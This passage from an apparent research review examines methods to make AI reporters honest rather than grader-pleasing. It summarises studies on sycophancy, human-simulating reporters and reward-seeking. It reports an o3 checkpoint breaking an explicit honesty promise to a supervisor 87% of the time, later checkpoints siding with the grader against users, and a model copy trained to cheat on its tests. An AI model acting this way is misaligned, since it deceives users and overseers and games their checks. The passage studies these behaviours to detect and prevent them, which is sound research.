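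A second experiment tried to separate the persona's knowledge of the model's reasoning from guesses based on surface clues. The researchers trained one persona for the model Gemma on reviews of Gemma's own answers. They trained a second on reviews of answers by another model, Qwen, which could not teach Gemma anything about its own intentions. They then swapped the instructions attached to the answers, so that answers written under biased instructions appeared with neutral ones and vice versa. This lowered the first persona's accuracy by 9.2 points and the second's by 4.5. The paper attributes the 4.7-point difference to knowledge of the model's reasoning. By this rough estimate, surface clues still accounted for about half of the effect, although the training data was designed to make them less useful.

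The adapter's running time also varied, because it depended on when the adapter became active. One version acts only after the answer and reuses what the model has already computed. The other is active from the start, so the model has to process the whole conversation again. The slower version had an overall accuracy of 96.0%, while the faster one had 84.8% or 87.3%, depending on the training data. A penalty on running time would have favored the less accurate reporter. But the slower version can also change how the model processes its own answer, so the extra time may not be why it was more accurate.

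The paper also compared adapters with linear probes on Qwen. The probes were right 88.2% of the time on topics included in training and 81.0% of the time on topics left out. For the adapter, the figures were 93.9% and 90.6%. The adapter is a much longer reporter than the probes, and it lost less accuracy on new topics. Adapters and probes differ in too many other ways for this to count as a test of length.

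### Telling the model who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* leaves the training answers imperfect and adds a description of the evaluator to each prompt. At test time, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any the model saw in training.

In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was trained on political articles labeled as strongly or moderately progressive or conservative. When the model was tested with the label "unbiased", an automated judge rated 64.8% of its responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The model scored 82.0% before training, so the correct labels undid slightly less than half of the drop caused by the biased articles. The judge and the model that wrote the training articles came from the same family, which may have influenced the ratings.

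In the second experiment, Qwen 2.5 judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting a wrong answer earned *s* points, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5. A label indicated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The test label described an evaluator who gives no credit for false agreement.

Averaged over the nine runs, false agreement fell from 47.9% to 21.6%, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Six runs learned to use the label, while the other three stayed about as sycophantic as the original model. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so the seed determined which solution training found.

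The scoring rule makes this test easier than it seems. When *s* is below 1, rejecting a wrong answer scores higher than accepting it. Training therefore rewarded honesty directly in the lower half of the range, and the test measured whether the model would continue that pattern. Developers could not supply such examples for tampering that no evaluator can detect.

A human simulator could use the labels too. If the prompt describes an ideal evaluator, the model might simulate an extremely careful person instead of reporting what it knows. Each experiment's comparison varied only the labels, so neither result is evidence about penalties for length, time, depth or weights.

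### Siding with the grader

Language models increasingly learn from automated graders. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more common. A *reward-seeking* model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Like a human simulator, it does as well as the intended model wherever the grader is right. Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on behavior alone cannot rule it out.

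Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart after training. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. According to one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. If the two copies then behave differently, each favoring what its grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a model that reads them in a prompt may recognize that it is being tested and respond to the test.

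They applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
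| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition. The documents' largest effect was therefore to make it keep its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

The researchers also tested preferences unrelated to honesty, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, although the strength of the trend varied between sets. The model's behavior changed much less over training when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents. In a separate comparison, the average shift toward the grader was 33 points for OpenAI's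 open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a copy trained to cheat on its tests.

The effect may depend on the training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect.

Højmark and colleagues varied the stage of training and the model's beliefs, but not length, running time, depth or weight norm. A later version of the model is also more capable in many ways. The results show that more training can move a model toward pleasing its grader, but not whether this happens because pleasing the grader is simpler.

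### Varied training as a rival explanation

A simplicity-based explanation of reward-seeking would be that "do what the grader rewards" is one short rule that can replace a separate rule for every task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, looks at the training process instead of the length of the result. It introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

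Variety might matter because it gives the model less practice at tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates, split evenly among its environments. Such a trick gets 1,000 updates of practice if the run covers ten environments, but only ten if it covers 1,000. A strategy that the model can practice everywhere gets all 10,000 either way, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

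*Physics of RL* uses a toy model of this competition in which each attempt at a task either reasons about reward or relies on a local trick. The model gets better at each approach faster the more often it uses it, and both can eventually reach a perfect score. In a single environment, reasoning about reward can win if it starts out more successful and the local trick improves slowly, or if it improves fast enough to overtake the local trick. With many environments, progress in one also helps in similar ones. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local tricks do, it takes over once there are enough environments, and the number required is higher the rarer it is at the start.

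This dependence on the starting point distinguishes the explanation from one based only on the final network's simplicity. A penalty on the final network doesn't depend on how the network began, but in the toy model the starting point can decide which strategy wins, even though both could reach a perfect score. Results for the networks that learned clock arithmetic also depended on where they started, which suggests that a penalty and the course of training can both influence the outcome.

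A commenter on the post points out that the toy model includes no penalty for the network capacity that skills use. If a thousand local tricks take up much more of a network than one general strategy, a penalty on weights would favor the general strategy even if it was very rare at first. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that are simple and that training favors as strongly as possible. Penalties on long reasoning might work in the other direction, since they would count against a model that stops to think about its grader. The toy model leaves these penalties out and assumes that reasoning about reward never lowers the score.

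For a reporter, varied training does not obviously favor direct translation or human simulation, because both can answer every kind of question. The outcome would depend on which starts out more common and which transfers better. A compact law could put the translator at a disadvantage here too. If the translator has to learn a separate cell pattern for each kind of object, practice with gliders does little to help it recognize diamonds, whereas a human simulator uses the same model of people for both. But if the translator learned a general way of deriving patterns from the law, practice on one kind of object would help with others.

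These applications to reporters go well beyond the evidence. The toy model allows only two kinds of attempt and assumes that getting better at one never helps with the other. Højmark and colleagues did not vary the number of environments, so the trend in o3 is consistent with the hypothesis but does not test it.

### What remains to be varied

These studies changed the following:

| Study | What the researchers compared | Length, time, depth or weight norm |
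|---|---|---|
| Roger and colleagues | detection methods on four tasks | none separately; model size changed with the task |
| Mallen and Belrose | types of probe and layers to read | depth of the layer, without a penalty |
| Burns and colleagues | model sizes, with and without the confidence term | size of the student, without a penalty |
| *Split Personality Training* | adapters, ordinary review and probes | running time as a side effect; layer and weight penalty for probes |
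| *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* | correct, shuffled and missing labels | none |
| Højmark and colleagues | stages of training and opposite beliefs | none |

The probes in *Split Personality Training* match the theory most closely. The researchers tried layers 10, 20 and 30, separately and together, and penalties on squared weights with strengths from 0.01 to 1,000. Layer 20 with a strength of 100 was the most accurate combination on a validation set, and they reported results only for that one. Results for the other combinations would show whether a stronger penalty makes a reporter more or less accurate on topics absent from its training data.

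None of the six studies reports how honesty on hard cases changes as developers strengthen a penalty on the reporter. The diamond programs would be convenient for testing this. Researchers could train adapters of many sizes on the trusted programs, with different amounts of weight decay and from different layers, and measure how well each one separates real positives from fake ones. They would need to run several random seeds for each setting, because the seed mattered so much in the addition experiment.

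Even a clear success would not test the case of a compact law whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out, because each program contains only a handful of actions and a reporter can find the diamond by following them. To test that case, researchers could make the programs run for thousands of steps under the same few rules, with the diamond encoded as a pattern across many variables. The honest reporter's task would grow, but the dishonest reporter's task would stay about the same size because the evaluator would still see three measurements.
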